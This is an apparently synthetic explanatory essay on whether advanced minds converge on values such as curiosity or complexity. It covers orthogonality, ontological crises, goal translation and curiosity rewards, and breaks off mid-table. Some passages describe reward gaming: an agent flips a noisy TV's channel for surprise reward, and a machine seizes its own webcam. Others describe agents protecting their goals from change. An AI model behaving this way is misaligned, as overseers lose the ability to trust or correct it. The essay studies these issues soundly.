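# Complexity, curiosity and free-energy minimization as proposed universal values of advanced minds

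## Goals, world models and measures of information

Several philosophers, physicists, neuroscientists and AI researchers have proposed that advanced minds will end up valuing the same thing, whatever they wanted at first, but they disagree about what it is. Their candidates include gaining information, making progress in compressing past observations into shorter descriptions, avoiding surprise, having the freedom to act, and complexity in the world at large. If one of these proposals is right, people could partly predict the values of a very capable machine before building it, and those values might even give the machine a reason to preserve humans.

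The standard test case is a machine whose only aim is to make paperclips. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces it to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose such a machine becomes far more capable than its builders and does a great deal of research, because knowing about metals and energy helps it make paperclips. Would it eventually want knowledge for its own sake, or a richer and more complex universe, and give up making paperclips?

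### Goals and intelligence

An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve something else. For example, an agent whose final goal is to make paperclips may seek wire as an instrumental goal. Decision theorists represent final goals with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. The agents in Tarsney's framework choose the strategy with the greatest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. If utility is the number of paperclips, a plan with an even chance of 300 paperclips or none (expected utility 150) beats a plan that yields 100 for certain. The framework allows any final goal, including making paperclips or gaining knowledge.

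In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows some exceptions. A system with very little intelligence may be unable to have complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But he sees no obstacle to a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi, and he concludes that we can't assume a superintelligence would have scientific curiosity.

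His argument draws partly on David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. But the argument still works if Hume was wrong, as long as an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs recommend. Even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan very well and lack the faculty for grasping them.

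The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible. Bostrom adds in a note that it does not make every combination of intelligence and goals easy to build. The thesis refutes the claim that all highly intelligent machines must become curious, but someone could grant that a brilliant, incurious paperclip machine is possible and still hold that most highly intelligent machines will drift toward curiosity.

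Heylighen (2026) attacks the thesis more directly in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He argues that an intelligence without values to mark what is relevant would face the frame problem, in which the number of possibilities to consider explodes beyond what any physical computer could work through. Large language models avoid this because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training text. He seems right that an intelligence needs some values, but his argument does not settle which ones. A paperclip machine also has a standard of relevance, since it can judge things by how much they affect paperclip production.

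Everyone in the debate can expect capable machines to look curious. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain instrumental goals help with a very wide range of final goals, and he counts acquiring many kinds of information among them. Yet he says that an agent "might not value knowledge and understanding for their own sakes". An agent that seeks knowledge only as a means has no use for a fact that could never alter its decisions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximizing agent, which explores while it expects exploration to bring more reward and stops once it is sure enough of its surroundings.

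Researchers disagree about how far instrumental convergence holds. Tarsney makes the thesis precise by asking whether an agent with a randomly drawn utility function would more likely than not pursue a given goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of the thesis fail to establish it in the strong form that arguments about power-seeking AI require.

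### World models and their replacement

An agent that plans needs a way to predict what its actions will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an approximation, within a bounded error, of the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that people also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators.

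A world model also fixes the list of things and states that an agent's goals can refer to. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this list and the predictions built on it an ontology. Ontological refinement replaces one world model with a more accurate one, whose basic things may differ. His example is an agent that thinks in classical physics, understands temperature as the movement of atoms, and wants to hold a region of space at a certain temperature. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental, and its new model may not mention them at all. Its utility function assigns numbers to states that no longer appear in its world model.

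Some refinements preserve the goal. De Blanc also tried a toy case in which an agent believes it is in a corridor of four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five. He had a program search for the translation between the two models that let each best reproduce the other's predictions. The old ends matched the new ends almost exactly, and the new middle place corresponded about equally to the two old middle ones. The translated goal gave utility 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everywhere else, which is what most people would have said. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and admits that it is intractable for large models.

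So an agent that refines its world model has to restate its goal, and sometimes the restatement is obvious. The physicist Max Tegmark has argued that in harder cases better world models push goals toward physical quantities. Whether they do depends on what guides the restatement. If an agent restates "paperclips" in terms of quantum fields and goes on making the same objects, it has changed only how it describes its goal.

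### Three senses of attractor value

An attractor value is a final goal that agents with many different starting goals supposedly move toward. Writers use the idea in at least three ways, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The most ambitious version claims that agents that reflect longer, or understand the world better, come to adopt the goal because of what they have understood. Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, states orthogonality as the denial of this claim, so that more thinking will not incline minds toward certain values. Bostrom gives a reason to expect agents to resist changes to their goals. An agent that now wants paperclips can foresee that fewer will exist if it stops wanting them, so it has an instrumental reason to protect its present goal. He lists exceptions, such as changing a goal to win a partner's trust or to save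 the resources needed to store it, and an experiment would have to exclude these. A good test would take agents with unrelated final goals and improve only their world models, or only give them more time to think. The claim would have real support if their goals then drifted the same way, to the detriment of their original goals and with no training reward pushing them. For example, a paperclip-making agent that studied physics would support the claim only if it kept studying when that meant making fewer paperclips.

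Selection can make a goal more common without any agent changing its mind, if agents differ in their goals, pass them on to copies or successors, and survive at different rates because of them. Heylighen gives the example of an animal that spits out a bitter berry because of its taste, which stands in for the poison that would otherwise have killed it. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, he calls such internal stand-ins vicarious selectors. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar filter among states, in which those that adopt power-enhancing technologies tend to survive and expand, regardless of the effect on human welfare. Evidence that a value was selected would be a population with varied goals, a record of which agents left more successors, and a comparison showing that the goal itself caused the difference. Heylighen thinks present language models have no such history of selection.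 They produce text for others and do nothing to maintain themselves, so he concludes that they lack the drives that selection gave to organisms.

The third use of the idea is hardly about goals at all. Some descriptions hold for every capable agent whatever it wants, and Richens and colleagues proved a good example. Take an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to n steps, and that does nearly as well on them as the best possible agent would. Its behaviour then contains enough information to reconstruct a world model. If P is the true probability of some transition and δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best agent, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

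√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If a transition has a probability of 0.5, an agent that performs optimally on goals of up to 101 steps must have that probability right to within about 0.07, or within about 0.007 for goals of up to 10,001 steps. The proof assumes a finite, unchanging environment that the agent fully observes. It does not cover agents that care only about their next step, which need no world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their surroundings.

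An agent that has a world model does not necessarily want one. A general-purpose machine would contain one whether its owner set it to make paperclips or to melt them down. A universal description of agents can be proved, which is stronger evidence than any available for reflection or selection, but the description cannot distinguish one agent's wishes from another's. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) presents convergent instrumental goals as the architecture of "universal values", on the ground that things like acquiring knowledge are prerequisites of intelligence. This inference is rather hasty, since oxygen is a prerequisite of human thought and few people count it among their ideals.

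### Measures of information

Most of the proposed values are quantities from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, or from its younger relative, algorithmic information theory.

Surprisal measures how unexpected an event was. It is −log₂ p, where p is the probability a model gave the event beforehand, and its unit is the bit. In *What is Entropy*, Baez (2024) explains that a fair coin flip carries 1 bit, and a particular result of three flips, with probability 1/8, carries 3 bits. The logarithm makes information add when probabilities multiply. Baez also sets puzzles about a trick coin that always lands heads. Five flips of it carry 0 bits for someone who knows the trick and 5 bits for someone who believes the coin is fair. Surprisal therefore depends on both the event and the model, and an agent can lower it by changing either one.

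Entropy is the average surprisal over all possible outcomes, −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a trick coin that always lands the same way has 0 bits for anyone who knows about the trick.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q. As *Entropy in Science of Science* (2025) sets out, it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. If Q is what an agent believed before an observation and P is what it believes after, the divergence is the information gain. An agent that thought heads and tails equally likely and then becomes certain of the result gains 1 bit.

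*The Census and the Second Law* (2017), a paper on dividing up seats in the U.S. House of Representatives, distinguishes information gain from a fall in uncertainty. If a forecaster is 90 percent sure of rain and drops to 50 percent after looking at the barometer, entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1, yet the information gain is still positive, at about 0.74 bits. An agent should therefore welcome this change if it values information gain, but not if it values certainty.

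Mutual information measures how much one variable conveys about another. It equals the entropy of one variable minus the average entropy that remains once the other is known. A witness who always reports a fair coin flip truthfully conveys 1 bit about it. One who is wrong at random a tenth of the time conveys about 0.53 bits, and one who guesses conveys none. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that processing the report further cannot increase this amount.

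Unlike these quantities, which all depend on probabilities, Kolmogorov complexity is defined for a single object. It is the length of the shortest program that prints the object and then halts. A string of a million 1s has a very short program, since the number one million takes only about 20 bits to write and the instruction to repeat adds a small fixed amount. A million coin flips almost always need about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of flips. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the object.

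Grünwald and Vitányi show that Kolmogorov complexity can differ greatly from entropy. A source that sends one of only two possible messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, yet each message could be a string of enormous complexity. Pure noise, such as a sequence of coin flips, also scores about as high as anything can on this measure, which is a concern for anyone who wants advanced minds to value complexity.

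### Conflicts among the proposed values

Researchers who build agents treat seeking surprise, avoiding surprise and keeping options open as separate rewards. In a large house, an agent that values surprise would head for rooms it has never entered, one that values low surprise would stay in the one room it can predict, and one that values open options would stand in the hallway within reach of every door and might never go through one. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) distinguishes novelty, information gain and empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens to it. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), human players' information gain fell as they used up the easy discoveries, while their empowerment kept rising. *SMiRL* (2019) describes its method, which rewards agents for keeping their states predictable, as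 the opposite of the usual search for novelty. According to *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024), minimizing surprise works best in chaotic environments and maximizing it works best in quiet ones, which is a difficulty for the view that every mind will end up pursuing the same one of the two.

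## The argument that better world models push goals toward physical quantities

Suppose an agent replaces its world model many times and restates its goal each time in the new terms. According to one argument, the restatements would add up to a trend, away from goals about things like paperclips and toward goals about energy, computation or information. It has four steps:

1. A better world model can leave an old goal undefined.
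2. The agent then has to reinterpret the goal before it can plan again.
3. Only goals stated in physical or informational quantities are sure to stay defined, however much the agent learns.
4. So repeated reinterpretation carries goals toward those quantities.

Different writers supply different parts of the argument. Tegmark's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues for steps 1 and 3, and de Blanc works on steps 1 and 2. Gillis comes nearest to the conclusion. He argues that a mind able to do pioneering science must be open to changes in its values, which leaves it free to fall into any "global attractors" that might exist. He gives the example of keeping as many options open as possible, but does not claim to know that any attractors exist.

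### Tegmark's physics challenge

Tegmark, following the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, holds that an AI with almost any goal has reason both to improve its world model and to keep its goal. But he thinks improving the world model can make the goal harder to keep. His example is a friendly AI told to maximize the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. It first encourages compassion and church attendance, but then reaches a complete scientific understanding of humans and discovers that there is no such thing as a soul. He thinks the same could happen to any goal stated in today's terms, such as maximizing the meaningfulness of human life.

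The soul goal may still be defined, because the number of souls in heaven could be zero whatever the AI does. An AI with an undefined goal cannot rank its plans at all, but an AI with this goal could still rank them if it assigned some tiny probability to souls existing. It would choose the plan that does best in that case, so it might go on filling churches. "Meaningfulness" looks like a better example of an undefined goal, because nobody could say exactly what it meant even before the discovery.

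Tegmark also describes a second way for knowledge to weaken a goal. People understand that evolution shaped them to have children, and they use contraceptives anyway, so an AI that understood where its goal came from might also find it banal. In *Friendly AI*, Tegmark (2017) imagines a robot that ants have built to share their goals and improve their anthills, and asks whether it would still care about anthills once it was as intelligent as a human. The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks because, by Tegmark's own account, people feel loyal only to their emotional preferences and not to the genetic goal behind them. People who use contraceptives are therefore keeping the goals they already had. An AI in the same position would keep the goals its training gave it and ignore the ones its builders had in mind. That would be a serious problem for the builders, but it doesn't show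 that understanding moves goals in any direction. Tegmark's other evidence is that children drop many of their goals as they grow up. But their bodies and brains change along with their beliefs, so growing up is a poor test of how a better world model affects goals.

Drawing on physics, he proposes that a truly well-defined goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, though it is not clear that time has an end. A function that measured goodness would have to score more than a googolplex of possible arrangements, most of them with no stars, planets or people. Human preferences give little guidance about those arrangements. Words like "delicious" and "meaningful" trace back to evolution, and a superintelligence might be unable to define them rigorously.

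Some functions of the arrangement have rigorous definitions. Entropy is one, and closed physical systems already evolve to maximize it, but the result is a uniform, unchanging universe that Tegmark doubts anyone would want. He lists five more quantities that seem definable: the fraction of all matter in the form of one organism, such as humans or *E. coli*; causal entropy, which stands in for future opportunities; the AI's ability to predict the future; the computational capacity of the universe; and the amount of consciousness in it, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi equates with integrated information. Tegmark finds it hard to see why any of these would stand out. Consciousness is a possible exception, since a universe without it would have no meaning by most definitions, but he asks whether 10 billion people in unbearable suffering are better than 9 billion happy ones.

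Tegmark concludes that the only goals people can currently program that are guaranteed to stay well defined are those expressed in physical quantities alone, and that there is no reason to believe any of them would protect humans. These claims are about what a programmer could specify, and he never says that an AI that had lost its first goal would adopt one of the quantities on his list. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) examines "Tegmark's physics challenge" as a possible weakness in the standard theory of AI goals, but doubting that theory falls well short of predicting how an AI's goals will change.

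The first item on Tegmark's list also makes it harder to extend his argument into a forecast. If bacteria are a definable arrangement of particles, then so are paperclips, which are much simpler. A paperclip maker could therefore restate its goal in terms of particles and keep pursuing it. To predict a drift away from paperclips, someone would have to show that only narrower quantities like entropy or computation stay defined, and even those might not keep their meaning when physics changes.

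### De Blanc's translation between models

De Blanc gives the example of a corridor that turns out to have five places instead of four, which is small enough to show one reinterpretation in full. Each of his models has a set of hidden states, a table of transition probabilities for each action, and a table of what the agent senses in each state. In the corridor, the agent can move left or right, and it can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither.

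He looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The new utility of a state s is then an average of the old utilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U_old(o), summed over the old states o.

To find φ he adds a second map in the opposite direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. He then uses each model to simulate the other. Take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, let the old model predict the result of moving left, and translate the result back. It should match what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree about what the agent will sense. His program searches for the pair of maps that minimizes the total mismatch,

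Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the old and new transition tables for action x, A₀ and A₁ are the tables of sensations, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over states. The search can get stuck in poor solutions, so he ran it ten times from random starting points. The best run gave these values for φ:

| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
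|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row is the translated goal of standing at the right end. Other goals translate less cleanly. An agent that wanted to stand one step short of the right end would get the third row. It would still head for new place 4, but it would count the middle of the corridor as about half as good. The middle is also the place least likely to return to itself when translated into the old model and back, with a probability of only 0.276.

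The goal of standing at the right end moved to its nearest analogue. The formula contains no utilities and does not favour natural quantities, and because every new utility is an average of old ones, the method cannot introduce a new thing to value. It also assigns a utility to every state of the new model, so no goal is left undefined. De Blanc's agent is therefore a counterexample to the idea that reinterpretation always shifts goals toward physical quantities.

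But this case is easy because the agent could see the ends of the corridor. Saved and damned souls, by contrast, might produce the same readings on all of the AI's sensors. The sensory part of the formula could not tell them apart in that case, and searches from different starting points might reach different answers.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines an exact translation between models that doesn't require a search. If λ and λ̂ describe things as lists of numbers in the old and new models, a linear ontology translation is a linear function Ψ that recovers the old description from the new one, so Ψ∘λ̂ = λ. When such a function exists, any goal that is a weighted sum of the old numbers can be rewritten exactly as a weighted sum of the new ones.

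### Concepts that survive a change of model

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem that helps with cases like de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. The two agents could also be one agent before and after a change of model. The theorem gives conditions under which the old hidden variable is guaranteed to be a function of the new ones, whatever they turn out to be.

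Two conditions are enough. The old variable must account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that the two are independent once its value is known, and each of X₁ and X₂ must determine the variable on its own. Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions in a gas at equilibrium. An observer can work out the temperature from any moderately large chunk of the gas, and once the temperature is known, the observer can learn almost nothing about a distant chunk from the details of this one. Because either chunk is enough to determine the temperature, a new theory's hidden variables must also determine it if they fully explain what the chunks have in common.

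The conditions are also necessary. A new model could use either X₁ or X₂ as its hidden variable, so an old concept that survives every choice must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. The result also holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits.

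So concepts can survive without being basic to physics. Another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is the bias of a die, which is not a fundamental quantity. The number of paperclips could probably qualify in some settings too. Suppose an agent weighs a sealed box of paperclips and also X-rays it. Either reading gives the number inside, and the errors in the two readings are independent. When both conditions hold, any later theory that explains why the readings agree must contain the number of paperclips in some form. But this is guaranteed only if the old and new models make the same predictions about the readings, and some pairs of observations have no variable that meets both conditions. Goals that refer to souls would have to be repaired in some other way.

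### Other ways to repair a goal

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagines a species that values warmth in the world for its own sake. Scientists then prove that heat is disordered kinetic energy. The species could despair that there is no real warmth, or it could conclude that warmth is fast-moving particles and go on valuing it. Yudkowsky recommends the second response as a default. The species then still prefers a warm summer to a cold winter, even though its value now refers to kinetic energy and might look as if it has drifted toward physics.

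The essay offers this as advice, not a prediction. An agent that has erased its feelings about warmth does not want them back, and an agent that values kinetic energy does not want to stop, so both are consistent. A confused agent that wants only to become consistent has no reason to pick one over the other. This seems to me the crux of the argument, because discovering what heat is does not settle what to value.

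Looking for the nearest analogue can also go wrong. Suppose the species had come to believe that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid was what made warmth good. The closest real thing to caloric might be electricity, which isn't what they wanted. Yudkowsky suggests returning instead to the feeling that came before the mistaken theory. People who wanted souls saved because they cared about others could likewise return to that care. An AI given only a count of souls would have no earlier feeling to return to.

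The wiki article *ontology identification* gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make diamonds, which its builders define as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. When the machine discovers nuclear physics, the sensible repair is to count any nucleus with six protons as carbon. But the physical facts don't determine whether carbon-14 should count, since it forms the same bonds but has two extra neutrons. According to the article, there is no known general formula for such repairs. The machine could ask its programmers, but only if it can still identify them once it models the world as quantum fields.

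A machine could instead keep its old model for judging outcomes. The article describes a hypothetical version of AIXI that can consider only universes made of classical atoms. To explain quantum experiments, it would conclude that its observations come from an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics. It would then try to maximize diamonds in the universe outside that computer. Its goal would stay the same, but its behaviour might make little sense to anyone else.

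Goals about the agent's own sensations avoid the problem, because the set of possible sensations stays the same when the world model changes. De Blanc rejects this option because builders care about the world, and because an agent may learn to manipulate the signal. For example, a machine that wants pictures of diamonds could take over its own webcam. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) instead defines utility over variables in the model that the agent learns, and proves for a simple example that the agent will not tamper with its observations. However, the builders' description of the variable may match nothing in the learned model, which brings back the original problem.

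Finally, the agent could become indifferent and give every outcome the same score. If the broken goal was its only one, it would then have no reason to do anything, including research. If it had several goals, it would act on the ones that survived. This gives the drift argument some support, since an agent with one durable interest in information and ten fragile interests in other things might end up with only the interest in information, though it would have valued information from the start.

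### Whether the repairs add up to a drift

None of these repairs leads to entropy or computation by itself, but a small bias could still matter over many repairs. Suppose each change of model breaks a goal about ordinary objects with probability b, and each repair lands on a physical quantity with probability r, after which the goal never breaks again. The chance that the goal is still about ordinary objects after k changes is (1 − br)ᵏ. If b is 0.5 and r is 0.2, that chance falls to about 35 percent after ten changes. If r is zero, because every repair finds another ordinary object, the goal will stay about ordinary objects however many changes there are. The first three steps of the argument are meant to show that goals about physical quantities would last, but they give no reason to think that agents would come to have such goals, and so no reason to think that r is above zero.

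An agent might choose a durable goal to avoid another crisis. But as long as it still wants paperclips, by Bostrom's argument it has reason to keep wanting them. Once the goal is undefined, that reason is gone, and the outcome depends on how its builders or its training set it up to repair its goal.

Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, accepts that goals change with world models, perhaps greatly, but rejects the claim that they converge. She finds the known methods of translating goals between world models, including de Blanc's, unsatisfying, and expects paperclips to seem less natural to more intelligent agents. She also thinks that values are simpler to specify when they reuse parts of a mind's architecture, which would make some combinations of mind and goal more likely than others. But different minds have different architectures, and theories of ideal rationality don't specify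 a utility function.

Gillis argues that humans survive changes of worldview because they have no single fixed utility function. Many partial perspectives within one brain work on the new idea, some do better than others, and they merge again. He infers that a machine rigid enough to keep pursuing paperclips could not do the radical science that would make it dangerous. His account may describe humans fairly well, but it doesn't rule out other designs. De Blanc's agent keeps a fixed goal through a change of model, though only in a simple corridor example. Among people, students who learn quantum mechanics mostly go on loving the same people and music, while losing a belief in God can change much of what a person values. A value's survival seems to depend more on whether it rested on the abandoned belief than on how much the physics changed.

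The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on undefined goals. It grants that a paperclip maker could keep translating its goal, but argues that the translation uses up computation, so the machine may lose to rivals that value intelligence directly. This selection argument requires that rivals exist and that the translation use enough computation to decide the contest, an amount the essay does not estimate. The essay lists findings that would count against its argument, such as increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets through major changes in how they represent the world.

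## Curiosity as information gain, and the noisy television

Suppose reflection or selection did turn a paperclip maker's goal into one about information. Curiosity is the most familiar goal of that kind, and AI researchers have built curious agents since the early 1990s. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Many tasks give too little reward to learn from. An agent in a maze, for example, may get none until it happens to reach the exit. Researchers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own learning or experience. To program this reward they had to define curiosity exactly, and they came up with at least three formulas, which can lead to opposite actions.

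### Three rewards called curiosity

Prediction error rewards an agent for being wrong about what happens next. If the agent takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′, its reward is the surprisal,

−log₂ p(s′ | s, a),

where p is the probability that its world model gave to s′. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace the idea to a 1991 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who used the distance between the predicted state and the real one.

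Information gain rewards an agent for changing its beliefs. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its beliefs after an observation, w′, from its beliefs before it, w:

D(w′ ‖ w).

Learning progress rewards an agent for getting better at prediction. The reward is

e(before learning) − e(after learning),

where e is the prediction error on the same observation. Schmidhuber proposed a reward of this kind in 1991 too, and later built his theory of compression progress on it.

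An example with two coins shows the difference between surprise and learning. The agent knows that coin A is fair. Coin B is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, so the agent expects heads from it three times in four. The agent may flip one coin. The table gives the average reward, in bits, from flipping each coin. Learning progress is how much less surprising the result would have been if the agent had already held its updated beliefs.

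| | Coin A | Coin B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1 | 0.81 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.31 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0.36 |

A surprise seeker flips coin A, although it has nothing left to learn about that coin, while an information seeker flips coin B. If B lands heads, the probability that it is two-headed rises from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of about 0.08 bits. If B lands tails, it must be fair, a gain of 1 bit. Weighting these gains by their probabilities, 3/4 and 1/4, gives an expected gain of 0.31 bits.

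The 0.81 bits of surprise in coin B have two parts. The agent can learn 0.31 bits of it. The other 0.5 is the randomness that would remain, on average, if somebody told it which coin it had: 1 bit if the coin is fair and none if it is two-headed. Researchers call the learnable part epistemic uncertainty and the rest aleatoric uncertainty. The same sum holds in general:

expected surprisal = expected information gain + average entropy of the noise.

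In a world without chance, the last term is zero, and surprise seekers and information seekers want the same things. Their preferences can differ more as noise increases, and they also diverge over time. Coin B had only two equally likely possibilities, so nobody can expect to learn more than 1 bit about it, however often they flip it. Coin A yields 1 bit of surprise on every flip, or 1,000 bits in 1,000 flips.

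### A television in a maze

A television showing static is like coin A with far more bits. An agent rewarded for surprise may therefore stop exploring and watch it, which is called the noisy-TV problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built such a television in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* to test whether this happens.

Rewarding surprise worked well in most of their study. They trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games, with prediction error as the only reward. Although the agents never saw the game's score, the better version of the agent outscored one that pressed buttons at random in 75 percent of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the pattern of remaining bricks gets harder to predict as more of them disappear, so a curious agent keeps hitting them. It also avoids losing its last life,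 because that takes it back to a wall of bricks it has seen many times. When two curious agents played *Pong* against each other, their rallies grew so long that they broke the game's software.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents often score well because game designers deliberately place new sights along the path to a high score. Their success may not mean that curiosity leads to competence in general. In a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, curious agents did worse than random ones.

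None of these games contained much noise, so the team turned to a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from a goal worth 1 point. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal did not find it in any trial, while agents also rewarded for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still came to reach the goal consistently after a long time. Unlike a purely curious agent, they also had the reward at the goal to draw them away from the screen.

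Even a perfect world model does not solve the noisy-television problem, because the agent's average surprise at each new channel still equals the entropy of the channels, which never falls. A poor model can cause a similar problem without any true randomness, because the agent keeps being surprised by whatever it fails to learn.

### Noise that the agent can switch on

One early remedy made agents ignore whatever they could not affect. The agent learns to compare the scenes before and after an action and guess which action it took. It measures prediction error only on the features that help with this guess. Static that flickers by itself doesn't help, so the agent mostly ignores it.

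The remedy fails if the agent has a remote control, because the noise then depends on what the agent does and gets through the filter, as Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) describe in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*. In the maze, the agent could change the channel, and one of the two kinds of agent that slowed down used the features from this remedy.

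This is a case of gaming the reward. The designers wanted the agent to explore the maze, but they rewarded it for being surprised. An agent that can produce surprises by pressing a button can collect reward indefinitely without learning anything. It has not malfunctioned, and it need not have any false beliefs about the television.

### Remedies for the noisy television

Two months after the maze study, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tried giving the agent a different thing to predict. They take a neural network f with random, fixed settings, which turns each observation x into a list of numbers. They train a second network f̂ to copy its output, and the reward is the copying error,

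‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The error tends to be small for observations like those the agent has seen before and large for unfamiliar ones. The correct answer is not random, since the fixed network always gives the same output for the same input.

The method did very well on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which a player may need hundreds of correct steps to earn any points. Agents with no access to the score consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. The best agent that also received the score often found 22.

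*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that it is unclear what this reward measures, or how fast it should fade as an agent returns to the same place. Noise can also still produce reward. The answer for each frame of static is fixed, but the frame itself is new, so the copying network may keep making errors on it. A sufficiently good learner, on the other hand, would copy f perfectly even on inputs it had never seen, and its curiosity would vanish. The team answers that ordinary training does not generalize that well, and supports this with a test on handwritten digits. That is good enough for playing Atari, but minds that learn far better than today's programs might generalize well enough to lose this kind of curiosity.

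Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, went back to rewarding improvement, partly because of a finding that people track their own learning progress when they explore. Their method, learning progress monitoring, uses two networks. One predicts the next observation. The other, g, predicts how large an error the previous version of the first network would have made. The reward is

r = g(o, a) − log MSE,

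where o is the current observation, a is the action, and MSE is the mean squared error of the current predictions. Static is as unpredictable for the new version as it was for the old one, so it earns about zero on average.

A theorem in the paper connects this reward to information gain. Let IG be the information gained about the settings of the predicting network. An idealized version of the reward satisfies

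r ≥ IG / c,

where c is a positive constant, equal to n/2 for n independent observations with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. If IG is zero, so is r, and under a further condition the reverse is also true. The proof assumes that the probability of the data depends on the network's settings only through the mean squared error. It also assumes that the updated network fits the data at least as well as the average network the agent still considers possible, weighted by how plausible each one is.

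Hou and colleagues conclude that the reward rises and falls with information gain, but a lower bound does not prove this. If c is 1, one experience could bring a gain of 1 and a reward of 5, and another a gain of 2 and a reward of 3. Both satisfy the inequality, but the agent would choose the less informative one. They also offer a proof that the second network is necessary, because comparing the current network with a single earlier one could give a negative reward while the agent was learning. That could happen only if the earlier network fit the new data better than the updated one, which is impossible if the update finds the best fit, as they intend it to in practice.

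The experiments provide stronger support. In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, the researchers compared their method, learning progress monitoring, with several others over ten runs. Without noise, a rival that rewards distance from remembered places did best, visiting about 1,276. Learning progress monitoring visited about 1,269, a figure inferred from its reported average over all the conditions. It came first with 1,434 when one wall showed static, and again with 1,340 when the agent saw a random photograph whenever it stood idle. Oddly, it covered more of the maze with noise than without.

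They also tested the methods on a simulated car in a valley, and counted how many of 100 combinations of position and speed each method reached. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

| Method | What it rewards | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
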